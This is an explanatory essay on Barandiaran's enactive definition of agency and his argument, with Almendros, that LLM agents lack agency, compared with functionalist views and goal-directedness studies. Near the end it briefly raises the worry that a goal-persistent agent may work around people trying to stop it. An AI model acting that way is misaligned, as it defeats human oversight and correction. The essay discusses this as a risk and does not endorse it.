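# Xabier Barandiaran on why AI built on language models lacks agency, and what that means for AI risk

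## What Barandiaran means by an agent

Xabier Barandiaran is a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country in Donostia–San Sebastián. He works within the enactive approach, the view that mind arises from the self-maintaining activity of a body in its environment. Since the 2000s he has tried to define minimal agency, the least a system must do to count as an agent. He and his colleagues developed their definition using bacteria, simulated cells and small robots, before large language models existed. He and Lola S. Almendros later claimed, based on that definition, that these models are not agents.

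Artificial intelligence already had many definitions of an agent. A classic textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, defined one as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most such definitions use words like "perception", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They started instead from a description they expected few people to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment.

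### Three conditions and five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues drew three conditions from this description. Individuality means the system produces or sustains itself and so distinguishes itself from its environment. Interactional asymmetry means the system, not its environment, is the source of changes in how the two interact. Normativity means the system acts by norms it generates itself, so it can fail by its own standard. They hold that agency in the most general sense requires all three conditions and nothing more.

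In their test cases, a gas in a container fails all three conditions, since only the container holds it together and there is nothing there to act or to fail. A cell undergoing passive osmosis maintains itself, and the flow may even benefit it, but ordinary physics drives the flow rather than the cell's organisation, so it fails on interactional asymmetry. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails on the same condition. The kitten's body sets the norm (stay within a survivable temperature) and the warming satisfies it, but the mother does the warming. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but isn't governed by any norm of that person's, so it fails on normativity and isn't an action. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient, using a mechanism tied to its metabolism, meets all three conditions.

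These judgments apply to particular interactions, so the same creature can be an agent in one interaction and not in another. The person with the tremor, for example, is an agent when reaching for a glass.

Interactional asymmetry was the hardest condition to state. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for what happens, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. One could look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost the same to such a measure, except for a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. System and environment influence each other under a set of conditions $Q$. At certain times the state $S$ of the system changes some of those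 conditions:

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $p$ stands for the conditions that change and $T$ for the interval in which the system changes them. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and his co-authors admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, so this part of the definition remains unfinished.

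### Why an observer cannot supply the boundary or the goal

A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" because somebody finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are mechanically connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. If agents also needed an observer to set their boundaries, that observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because it sets its own boundary by continually rebuilding its chemistry and its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues take this contrast from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact gets its identity from people.

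The regress seems to support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that some observers must draw their own boundaries, or nobody would ever draw one, but not that every agent must, because a self-maintaining observer could draw another system's boundary and end the regress. The stronger conclusion probably rests on their naturalism. They want agency to be something a scientist could discover in a system, which rules out a boundary that shifts with the observer's interests. They treat goals the same way, since an observer who judges a system's success by the observer's own standard hasn't shown that the system has one. They explicitly conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as optimising an externally fixed function.

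Their full definition describes a kind of organisation that would produce all three conditions. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular coupling with its environment, if two things hold:

- It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions that the environment affects.
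- It alters its coupling with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes.

The mutual dependence gives individuality, the requirements for keeping the network going give normativity, and the altering of the coupling gives interactional asymmetry.

The definition doesn't mention cells, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life isn't necessary for agency, though it is sufficient, at least where a living thing has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. The processes in the definition could be chemical reactions, large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. So the theory does not rule out artificial agents in principle.

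### From tornadoes to protocells

Barandiaran (2025) states the current version of his theory in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. He keeps the three conditions, though he now calls interactional asymmetry "causal asymmetry", and adds an account of how agents could arise from matter that contains no agents.

Rocks and planetary systems persist because physical forces hold them together, and they do nothing to stay as they are. A tornado is closer to being an agent because its large-scale pattern helps keep the air moving in the way that sustains the pattern, as long as energy flows through it. Barandiaran grants such systems a rudimentary self but not agency, because a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

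Barandiaran counts a protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, as a basic autonomous agent once it regulates what passes through its membrane or swims towards food. In his example, three chemicals produce one another in a loop fed by food molecules, and one step of the loop also produces the molecules of a membrane that encloses the whole system. The loop runs down if the membrane lets food in too slowly, and the cell bursts if food enters too fast.

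The protocell is precarious, meaning that it will break down unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. Precariousness is central to the theory because norms come from it. The cell ought to act in certain ways because it will soon cease to exist if it does not, and this is true whether or not anyone observes it. In a footnote, Barandiaran explains that he does not start from robots because they depend on humans for their design and continued existence. He does not limit agency to organisms, though, and lists governments alongside dogs and humans as systems to which people correctly attribute it.

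### A norm in a model cell

The mainstream account of natural norms in the philosophy of biology, which Ruth Millikan developed, appeals to history. A heart that doesn't pump is defective because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013), Barandiaran and Egbert instead locate the norm in a cell's present organisation and build a mathematical model to show how that could work.

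The model tracks $[A]$, the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the cell's self-producing metabolism, against $[F]$, the concentration of food:

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

The middle term is growth, in which two units of A and one of F become three of A. The first term is the same reaction running backwards, and the last is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set $k_b$ at 0.45 and both $k_f$ and $k_d$ at 1.

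Growth depends on the square of $[A]$ and decay only on $[A]$ itself, so a cell with too little A cannot outpace its own decay. With food at 1.4 the dividing line lies at 1.76. A cell that starts above it settles at 7.57, and a cell that starts below it dies. With less food the two values move towards each other, and they meet when

$$[F] = \frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}} \approx 1.09$$

If food stays below that level the cell always dies, however much A it has at the start.

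When a cell has $[A] = 3$ and food is at 1.0, the three terms are −2.025 + 4.5 − 3, so $[A]$ falls at a rate of 0.525. The cell is alive, with a working metabolism, but it is on its way to death. Barandiaran and Egbert call this the precarious region. Raising the food to 1.4 changes only the growth term, from 4.5 to 6.3, so $[A]$ rises at a rate of 1.275. Since 3 is above the dividing line of 1.76, $[A]$ climbs to 7.57 and stays there.

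After about 2.2 units of the model's time at food level 1.0, $[A]$ has dropped to 1.76 and a rise in food to 1.4 comes too late. To stop the decline, food must exceed about 1.56 at $[A] = 1.5$ and 2.15 at $[A] = 1$. Barandiaran and Egbert define a "normative field" that gives, for each precarious state, the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back in time. At even lower $[A]$, the cell enters a terminal region, where it is still alive but no possible increase is fast enough, for instance because the membrane limits how much can enter.

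Even before the cell does anything, its metabolism determines which changes would be good or bad for it. This is norm-establishing, which means setting the standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails. The modellers chose constants that make both a living and a dead state stable, but given those constants, the chemistry determines the boundary between the two. Norm-following is behaviour that meets such a standard. Barandiaran and Egbert take this distinction from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, and make it measurable by saying that a cell follows its norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the normative field.

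Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell a way of moving modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*. The cell swims straight ahead while food seems to be increasing and otherwise turns in a random direction, with some random error in its reading of the food level. They describe three typical runs from different distances. In one, the cell first drifted slightly against the gradient, then headed the right way too late and died. In another, it started in the precarious region, swam towards food, strayed and recovered, then strayed out of safety again and got back. Barandiaran and Egbert say that this cell made mistakes on its way to viability. In a simpler version, where the cell always heads straight for the food, movement saves many cells that would have died had they stayed put, but a cell in what the paper calls the futile region dies even though it swims exactly as its norm requires.

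Barandiaran and Egbert point out a weakness in their own model, which is that the swimming mechanism responds to food and not to the state of the metabolism. The mechanism works because more food is always good for this cell, but they question whether such a system can really be called an agent. They allow that the model may also fall short on individuality and interactional asymmetry. They would prefer movement that depends on $[A]$, so that the processes that establish the norm also help to steer the behaviour. Some real bacteria do move in a way that depends on their metabolism.

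### Whether a cell can be wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013) that cells have only dispositions, not norms. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, and keeps it even inside plastic wrap. A heavy smoker has a disposition to light up. When a doctor tells the smoker to stop, the smoker may hold back while the urge persists. For these critics, a norm differs from a disposition because it comes from outside and can inhibit what one is inclined to do, and nobody is in a position to correct a bacterium.

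This draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. In his example, a pupil who has learned to add 2 gives 1004 as the answer to 1000 + 2, and explains that he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. Whatever anyone does will fit some reading of some rule. Following a rule therefore requires being able to tell being right from seeming right, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that only those whom others have corrected can do this. On their view, norms are established by a community, so a solitary organism cannot establish them. They agree that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and may fail to keep the cell alive, but they deny that this makes the behaviour incorrect, partly because nobody could distinguish a failure of the cell from the effect of a hostile environment.

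The protocell model answers the point about hostile environments rather well. The cell that strayed and recovered went against its norm and lived, while a cell in the futile region follows its norm and dies. Behaviour and survival come apart in both directions, so by this standard a living cell can be wrong. There is also a difference between a bacterium and a lump of sugar that talk of dispositions passes over. Dissolving does nothing to keep the sugar in existence, whereas swimming feeds the metabolism on which the swimming depends. (The model itself leaves out that dependence, since its cells swim at the same speed however little A they have left.)

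The reply is weaker against Wittgenstein's argument. No cell in the model can tell being right from seeming right, and making its movement sensitive to $[A]$ would not change that. Barandiaran and colleagues already use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for minimal cases, so their best course may be to stop speaking of norms in cells and keep the claim that a cell has goals set by its own conditions of survival. The remaining disagreement would be about what makes a living system special. Heras-Escribano and colleagues point to a history of adaptation and selection, while Barandiaran points to what the system is doing now to keep itself going.

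### Habits as a second level of agency

Much of what people do has little to do with metabolism, and Barandiaran has long insisted that the mind is not just an extension of biology. He proposes a second level of agency, which he calls sensorimotor and which is built from habits. By a habit he means a pattern of sensing and moving that persists because carrying it out strengthens the mechanisms that produce it. Smoking a cigarette, for example, makes a smoker more likely to smoke the next one. Habits are also precarious in their own way, because they fade without enough repetition and need surroundings that keep allowing them and variation within limits.

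Barandiaran thinks an agent needs more than one habit. William James described animals as bundles of habits, and Barandiaran thinks of the bundle as an ecology in which habits compete, support one another and follow on from one another. On his account, sensorimotor agency begins when keeping the bundle coherent becomes the main principle that governs behaviour. Goggles that invert the visual field illustrate the norms at this level. They disrupt the many ways the wearer coordinates looking and reaching, and the wearer has to restore that coordination even if their life isn't in danger.

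Part of the case for this comes from a simulated robot that steered towards a light, with two coupled oscillators representing the sensory and motor areas of a brain. The experimenters recorded its sensory input and played the recording to an identical robot. The first robot's internal activity kept to a distinct pattern. The second robot received the same input, but its activity wandered over nearly the whole range of possible states because slight differences at the start or small fluctuations were enough to disrupt it. The pattern evidently depends on live feedback between moving and sensing. The experiment does not settle whether the pattern also maintains itself or has norms.

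*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018), a study from the University of Auckland, applies the 2009 definition to a simulated robot. The robot's controller strengthens the patterns of sensing and moving that the robot repeats and lets the others fade. Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their own viability. He compares this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one that depends on metabolism and one that does not. Egbert is Barandiaran's co-author on the protocell model, so this is not a fully independent test of the definition, and critics within the field regard models of this kind as too minimal to account for intelligent behaviour. Still, it is about as near as this research has come to an artificial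 agent in Barandiaran's sense. The candidate agent is a pattern of activity that lasts only as long as the robot keeps performing it, rather than the robot itself.

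## Why he denies that language models with tools and loops are agents

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, last revised in March 2026), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 definition to large language models. They conclude that ChatGPT and similar systems do not meet its conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet that of interactional asymmetry. They base this conclusion on how the systems work, and treat performance as a separate question.

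### One token at a time

Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, because later models keep its basic design. GPT-3 splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that places it near tokens with related uses. The lists then pass through 96 blocks of calculation. In each block, a mechanism called attention works out how much each token matters to the others, and a neural network transforms the result. After the last block, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "Elephants don't play", for instance, the model might well produce "chess", because that completes the title of a famous robotics paper.

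The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these calculations, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets the parameters. Afterwards, processing text doesn't change them, so only the text changes from one step to the next.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare this with Leonard Shelby, the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. Leonard still knows what he learned before he lost that ability, and he uses notes and photographs to guide what he does later. A language model likewise has what it learned in training and a written record of the conversation so far.

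### Five additions

Engineers surround the model with scaffolding, meaning software that supplies memory, planning prompts, tools and repeated calls. The industry calls the result an LLM agent (LLM stands for large language model). Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish five additions:

- **Extended memory.** Software summarises earlier text, stores the summary outside the model and puts it back into the input when needed, much as a person uses a notebook.
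- **Planning.** A prompt tells the model to split a task into steps and write down a plan before following it. More elaborate versions have the model draw up several plans and compare them.
- **Self-evaluation.** The model gets its own output back with a request to find and fix mistakes.
- **Tools.** The model writes commands that other programs carry out, such as running code or searching the web.
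- **Several models working together.** They divide up a task, criticise one another's results and select the best.

Developers now train planning and self-evaluation directly into so-called reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

An LLM agent often works with nobody watching, so a wrong step that a person in a chat would ignore becomes the basis for the next one. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that designs and executes a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps independently has a 98% chance of going right, the chance that all 50 do is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. This holds only if the system never catches its own mistakes, which is one of the claims later experiments have tested.

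### What would the individual be?

To judge whether a language model produces itself, Barandiaran and Almendros consider three things that could count as the model: the text being processed, the transformer (the kind of neural network behind these models) and the hardware. The text is only what the model works on. The transformer is a set of fixed operations that blindly transform any input. The hardware runs in the same way whatever it computes, and it remains when it computes nothing. None of the three makes or maintains itself, and people have to do both from outside.

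Infants depend on other people too, so dependence can't be the whole objection. Unlike a model, an infant also keeps itself alive through its own activity. A bacterium falls apart if it stops metabolising, but a model that nobody runs stays exactly as it was.

Scaffolding makes this less clear than it was for GPT-3. When an LLM agent writes notes and reads them later, its activity affects it, if the notes count as part of the system. One could even look for individuality in the content of the notes, as Barandiaran does in habits. A way of working that the agent records, follows and records again would persist partly because the agent keeps following it. But the pattern would lack the precariousness Barandiaran requires, because a file stays on a disk until somebody deletes it, whereas a habit fades without repetition.

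### Norms from outside

During basic training, a program measures the model's error on each token of a text. The standard measure, or loss, is

$$L = -\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "chess" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and at 50% it is 0.69. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Later stages of training replace the next token with other standards, such as the ratings of human judges, the scores of a second model that learned from human labels, or a written list of principles. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that all this is external to the model's own operations. Once training ends, the model runs without anyone computing the loss at all.

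Nothing is at stake for the model, either. Unlike the simulated protocell, which dies without enough food, a language model that gives a wrong answer continues to exist as before. Developers do decide to retire models that perform badly, but poor performance does not itself cause the model's own organisation to break down.

Ruth Millikan traces norms to a history of selection, and someone who agrees with her could object that training is such a history. On that view, a model has its parameters because they predicted text well, so a bad prediction fails by the model's own standard. Barandiaran and Egbert rejected this approach to norms, so this step in the argument will persuade only people who agree with them about where norms come from.

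Barandiaran and Almendros explain why the output of these models still looks purposeful. People wrote the training texts for purposes, and the structure of those texts carries over into the output, which makes the models "purpose-structured". Fine-tuning then keeps the output within limits that people find sensible, which makes the models "purpose-bounded". In their view, the models still lack a purpose that guides the whole process and any concern for whether it succeeds.

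### The condition that scaffolding partly meets

Barandiaran and Almendros concede more on interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt. They picture it as then rolling downhill along a path set by the prompt and the parameters, apart from some randomness. But every token it produces becomes part of its next input, and a model that has a plan to follow, files to edit and a search engine to query can change the conditions under which it will run next. They describe this as partly reshaping the landscape it rolls through, and they accept that it moves the source of the interaction towards the model.

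They don't think this is enough without the other two conditions. The full definition requires changes that help maintain the processes that make up the agent, and a system that doesn't maintain itself has no such processes. The closest of the 2009 cases is the Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the person's own body but doesn't follow any of their norms. An LLM agent's behaviour is far more orderly than a tremor, but on this account the order comes from other people's standards.

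*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* also concludes that current models are not agents yet, but suggests that combining an existing agent architecture with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments, might produce agency. For Barandiaran and Almendros, more modules would not help as long as a system's identity and norms still came from outside it.

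### An automaton that converses

Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as automata. An automatic system can carry out a series of operations without human intervention, while an autonomous one defines its own identity and norms. They define an operation as a sequence of events that somebody can describe by its end state, and an action as something the agent itself defines in carrying it out. They call anything that can be described in both ways a "task". For example, a human translator translates a letter as an action, while a language model does it as an operation.

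They reserve "purpose" for humans and "end state" for machines but allow "goal" for both, so an engineer can say that an LLM agent has a goal without contradicting them. They also grant that if "autonomous agent" only means an automatic system that completes a sequence of tasks efficiently, language models with the right extensions may already qualify.

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" because it can hold a conversation and because it is an intermediary between people and much of what humanity has written and digitised. They also call it a "library-that-talks", and they estimate that GPT-3's training text equalled about two million books. The person who talks to it has a real experience of conversation but supplies part of the other speaker, much as one does when imagining a conversation with a friend.

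Unlike earlier automata, a language model can take commands in ordinary language. It can also give such commands to itself or to other models, and partly check whether the results match the commands. Barandiaran and Almendros regard this as the capacity that brings it closest to human agency, and LLM agents depend on it.

### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Barandiaran and Almendros claim that language models never "realize" a mistake unless somebody prompts them to look for one, and they take this as evidence that the models lack norms. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this claim in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had seven models begin solving mathematics problems and stopped each one after 100 tokens. Another model then planted an error in the text, such as a misplaced decimal point. The original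 model continued from the altered text, which was presented as its own, with no hint that anything was wrong.

R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 96.4% of a set of school problems normally and 89.3% after a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which its developers did not present as a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. Command R7B, the smallest of the seven models, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. In one wage problem, Llama continued from a planted overtime rate of 1.5, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the question and recalculated.

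So "never" is wrong, though models are unreliable at noticing and correcting their own errors. Silver and colleagues found that models often missed simple errors, and note that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. *AhaPro* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports an overall improvement when a model revised steps with a confidence below 0.5. But the researchers chose the threshold and supplied the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model notices errors unprompted.

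Self-correction removes some of the evidence Barandiaran and Almendros relied on, but not their main reasons for denying that models have norms. When Llama corrected the overtime rate, the standard came from the wording of the question. R1 learned to reason by being rewarded for answers that passed an external check. Both models seem to have followed norms that they did not establish.

This finding makes the comparison with bacteria awkward. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argued that cells have no norms because a cell cannot tell being right from seeming right and nobody can correct it. A reasoning model that checks a number against the question and changes it comes closer to making that distinction than any cell does, and it has been corrected many times in training. A cell seems to have the part of normativity that matters to Barandiaran but not the part that matters to his critics, and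 roughly the reverse is true of a reasoning model.

### Memory and the boundary of the system

Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model has no internal state and is therefore purely reactive. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts up to a million, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and can use tools and run several subagents in parallel. A longer input doesn't alter the parameters, so the claim may still be true of the transformer, but it isn't true of a whole LLM agent, which carries plans, notes and files from one step to the next.

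It's not obvious that they can choose the transformer as the relevant unit. They argued, when discussing individuality, that one can hardly say what the system is. If so, they can't also draw the boundary around the transformer to show that the system only reacts. Their concession about scaffolding and asymmetry is easier to defend than the flat claim that there is no internal state.

Memory probably matters less to their case than the comparison with *Memento* suggests. They write that Leonard uses his notes to regain the agency he lost to amnesia. But by the 2009 definition he never lost it, since he is alive and has to act to stay alive. If someone who cannot form memories is still an agent, a lack of memory doesn't disqualify a language model, and a better memory won't make it an agent.

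### Performance on paid work

Barandiaran and Almendros reported that LLM agents scored far below humans on tests of multi-step work, and thought it too early to say whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents. Those scores are now out of date. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues assembled 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the written brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

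The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. That was still well short of the professionals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, is better at coding and reasoning. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that neither Fable 5.2 nor any of five other models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

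Better scaffolding probably accounts for some of the rise. A Chinese news report on the mid-2026 results, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes a separate "critic" agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it passed or the budget ran out. But the same report suggests that such checks can't be fully trusted, because AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three when they replaced the human ones. Barandiaran and Almendros cite an earlier finding consistent with this, that language models are not much better at judging plans than at making them.

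They also expected LLM agents to be efficient only at enormous computing cost, because they make up for their lack of purpose with redundancy, such as repeated planning and checking. 新智元 gives the spending limit for Claude Fable 5 as $150 per project, which is below the median human price of $200. But most attempts failed. If the agent had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, against an average human price of about $630. Their expectation was therefore at least plausible for mid-2026, although actual spending may have been lower.

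These scores cannot refute the main argument, because its premises are about how a system is organised. The client's brief sets the standard for each project, so a system that passed all 240 would have met standards set by other people. That would not show whether it had any standards of its own. For the same reason, the poor scores of earlier systems never supported the argument.

The scores do bear on a question Barandiaran and Almendros leave open, whether a system can complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. If they are right that these systems are not agents, the scores increasingly suggest that it can. Someone who is sure that such work requires agency can instead conclude that their definition leaves something out. Better benchmark results will not settle this disagreement.

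### Whether digital agents are possible

Barandiaran and Almendros apply their verdict only to the current language model architecture. Anything like a transformer may never meet some requirements, such as having a living body, but they can imagine variations that would bring a system's operations closer to living action. Scale alone would not be enough, because they are concerned with how processes are organised and depend on one another. To meet the 2009 definition, a program would need processes that keep one another going, and it would have to regulate its interactions with its environment so that those processes don't run down. Such a program would be fragile in a way that engineers normally try to prevent with backups and automatic restarts.

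Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless think that a genuine digital agency "might still be open for discovery". People discovered many of the abilities of language models after building them, and the models' computation is too vast for any human to follow step by step. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "deep digitality" and compare it with the depth of matter, from which living agents once emerged. They think something similar might happen in computers.

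## Functionalist accounts of AI agents and the argument from goals to power-seeking

Many philosophers and computer scientists reject the definition of agency behind Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict. Functionalists hold that mental properties and agency depend on what a system's states do, not on what it is made of or whether it maintains itself. On this view, a system is an agent if it represents its surroundings, draws inferences from what it represents and chooses actions that serve a goal, however it came to have that goal.

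Barandiaran and Almendros give a fair illustration of the view they oppose. Someone who reads that it will rain takes an umbrella because they know umbrellas keep people dry. A language model can make the same inference. It can't see the sky, but a person reading the forecast indoors can't either. It has no hand to pick up the umbrella, but it can tell its user to take one, or signal a car to close its sunroof. They agree that if this kind of inference is what makes a mind, it is hard to deny that such systems are agents.

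### From earthquakes to reinforcement learning

The functionalist they discuss most is Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Yale, who in 2023 described language models as agency without intelligence, meaning that people have built systems that can act successfully without understanding anything. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier defined an agent as a system that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment. They accepted that this definition makes "no difference between Jan and an earthquake", where Jan is their example of a human being. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier (2023) objects that a term covering both explains no more than the word "cause" does.

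Floridi and Sanders also had a narrower test, which required a system to interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles pass this test but are not agents. Wong (2025) criticizes much of the literature, including Floridi's work, for assuming that artificial systems can act.

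In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learns. In supervised learning, the system learns to match correct outputs, as GPT-3 did in its basic training. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards over a whole episode, so training can strengthen an output that brings no immediate reward but leads to a better position later, such as a sacrifice in chess. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only this kind of training teaches a system to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. Butlin has also argued that a system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

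Reasoning models such as R1 have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a chain of reasoning only for the final answer it leads to. Butlin's test therefore suggests that further training can turn a language model that is not an agent into one that is, with no change in its architecture. On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, the further training makes no such difference, because the reward comes from outside the system either way.

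Other functionalists treat agency as a matter of degree. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes it as a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it can act for reasons. A chess program might score high on planning and low on direct effects on the world.

*Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), lists seven capacities of an agent. An agent can represent its environment, direct its resources at a goal, estimate the value of possible actions, choose between them, plan and monitor a sequence of them, learn from results it didn't expect, and do all this more or less independently. They call this set a "functional kind" because the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change.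 A sponge larva has a few of them. It swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton put a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room at a similarly low level. Neither an earthquake nor a grain of sand in a current has any of these capacities, even if the grain follows the same path as the larva.

Barandiaran would count the larva as an agent but not the vacuum cleaner, since only the larva keeps itself alive by what it does. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent. They note that people set most of the goals of today's AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, while agents in nature also form and revise their own final goals. They don't think this difference disqualifies the taxi from being an agent.

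### Measuring how fully a system pursues a goal

If agency comes in degrees, researchers can try to measure it. The obvious method is to see how often a system reaches its goal, but a system can fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula amounts to

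$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means that it did so, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

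In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given, which are each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 15.9 cm, its GD is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5.

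To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for instance by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts with errors of the size they had found. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, running each model 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In the harder tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt the work.

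No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of the five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score but did not make it fully goal-directed.

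The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the measure seems to capture a fairly stable property. But the models date from 2025 or earlier and had no scaffolding beyond a simple loop, so the results are a poor guide to how persistent current LLM agents are. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might skip a measurement because it was pursuing brevity.

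Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose looking inside the model instead. They divide agency into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences whatever the task), independent operation (going ahead without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (finding another way when the first one fails). For each dimension, they would train a probe, a simple program that reads a property off a model's internal activity, and then raise or lower that activity with "agency sliders". Regulators could set limits for each use, and insurers could charge more for systems that score higher. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested any of this. In one of their examples, an agent that runs critical infrastructure is low in rigidity and independence but high in goal persistence, to make it reliable. This choice is questionable because a system that works around obstacles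 to its goal may also work around people who try to stop it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why behaviour alone can mislead. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model had probably learned from its training texts that keys in puzzles tend to matter, but an observer might conclude that it wanted keys. The researchers also trained probes that recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, which for a functionalist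 is better evidence of a goal than success alone.

### Whether an output is an action

Barandiaran and Almendros need not dispute any of these measurements, since the researchers chose the goal in each experiment.

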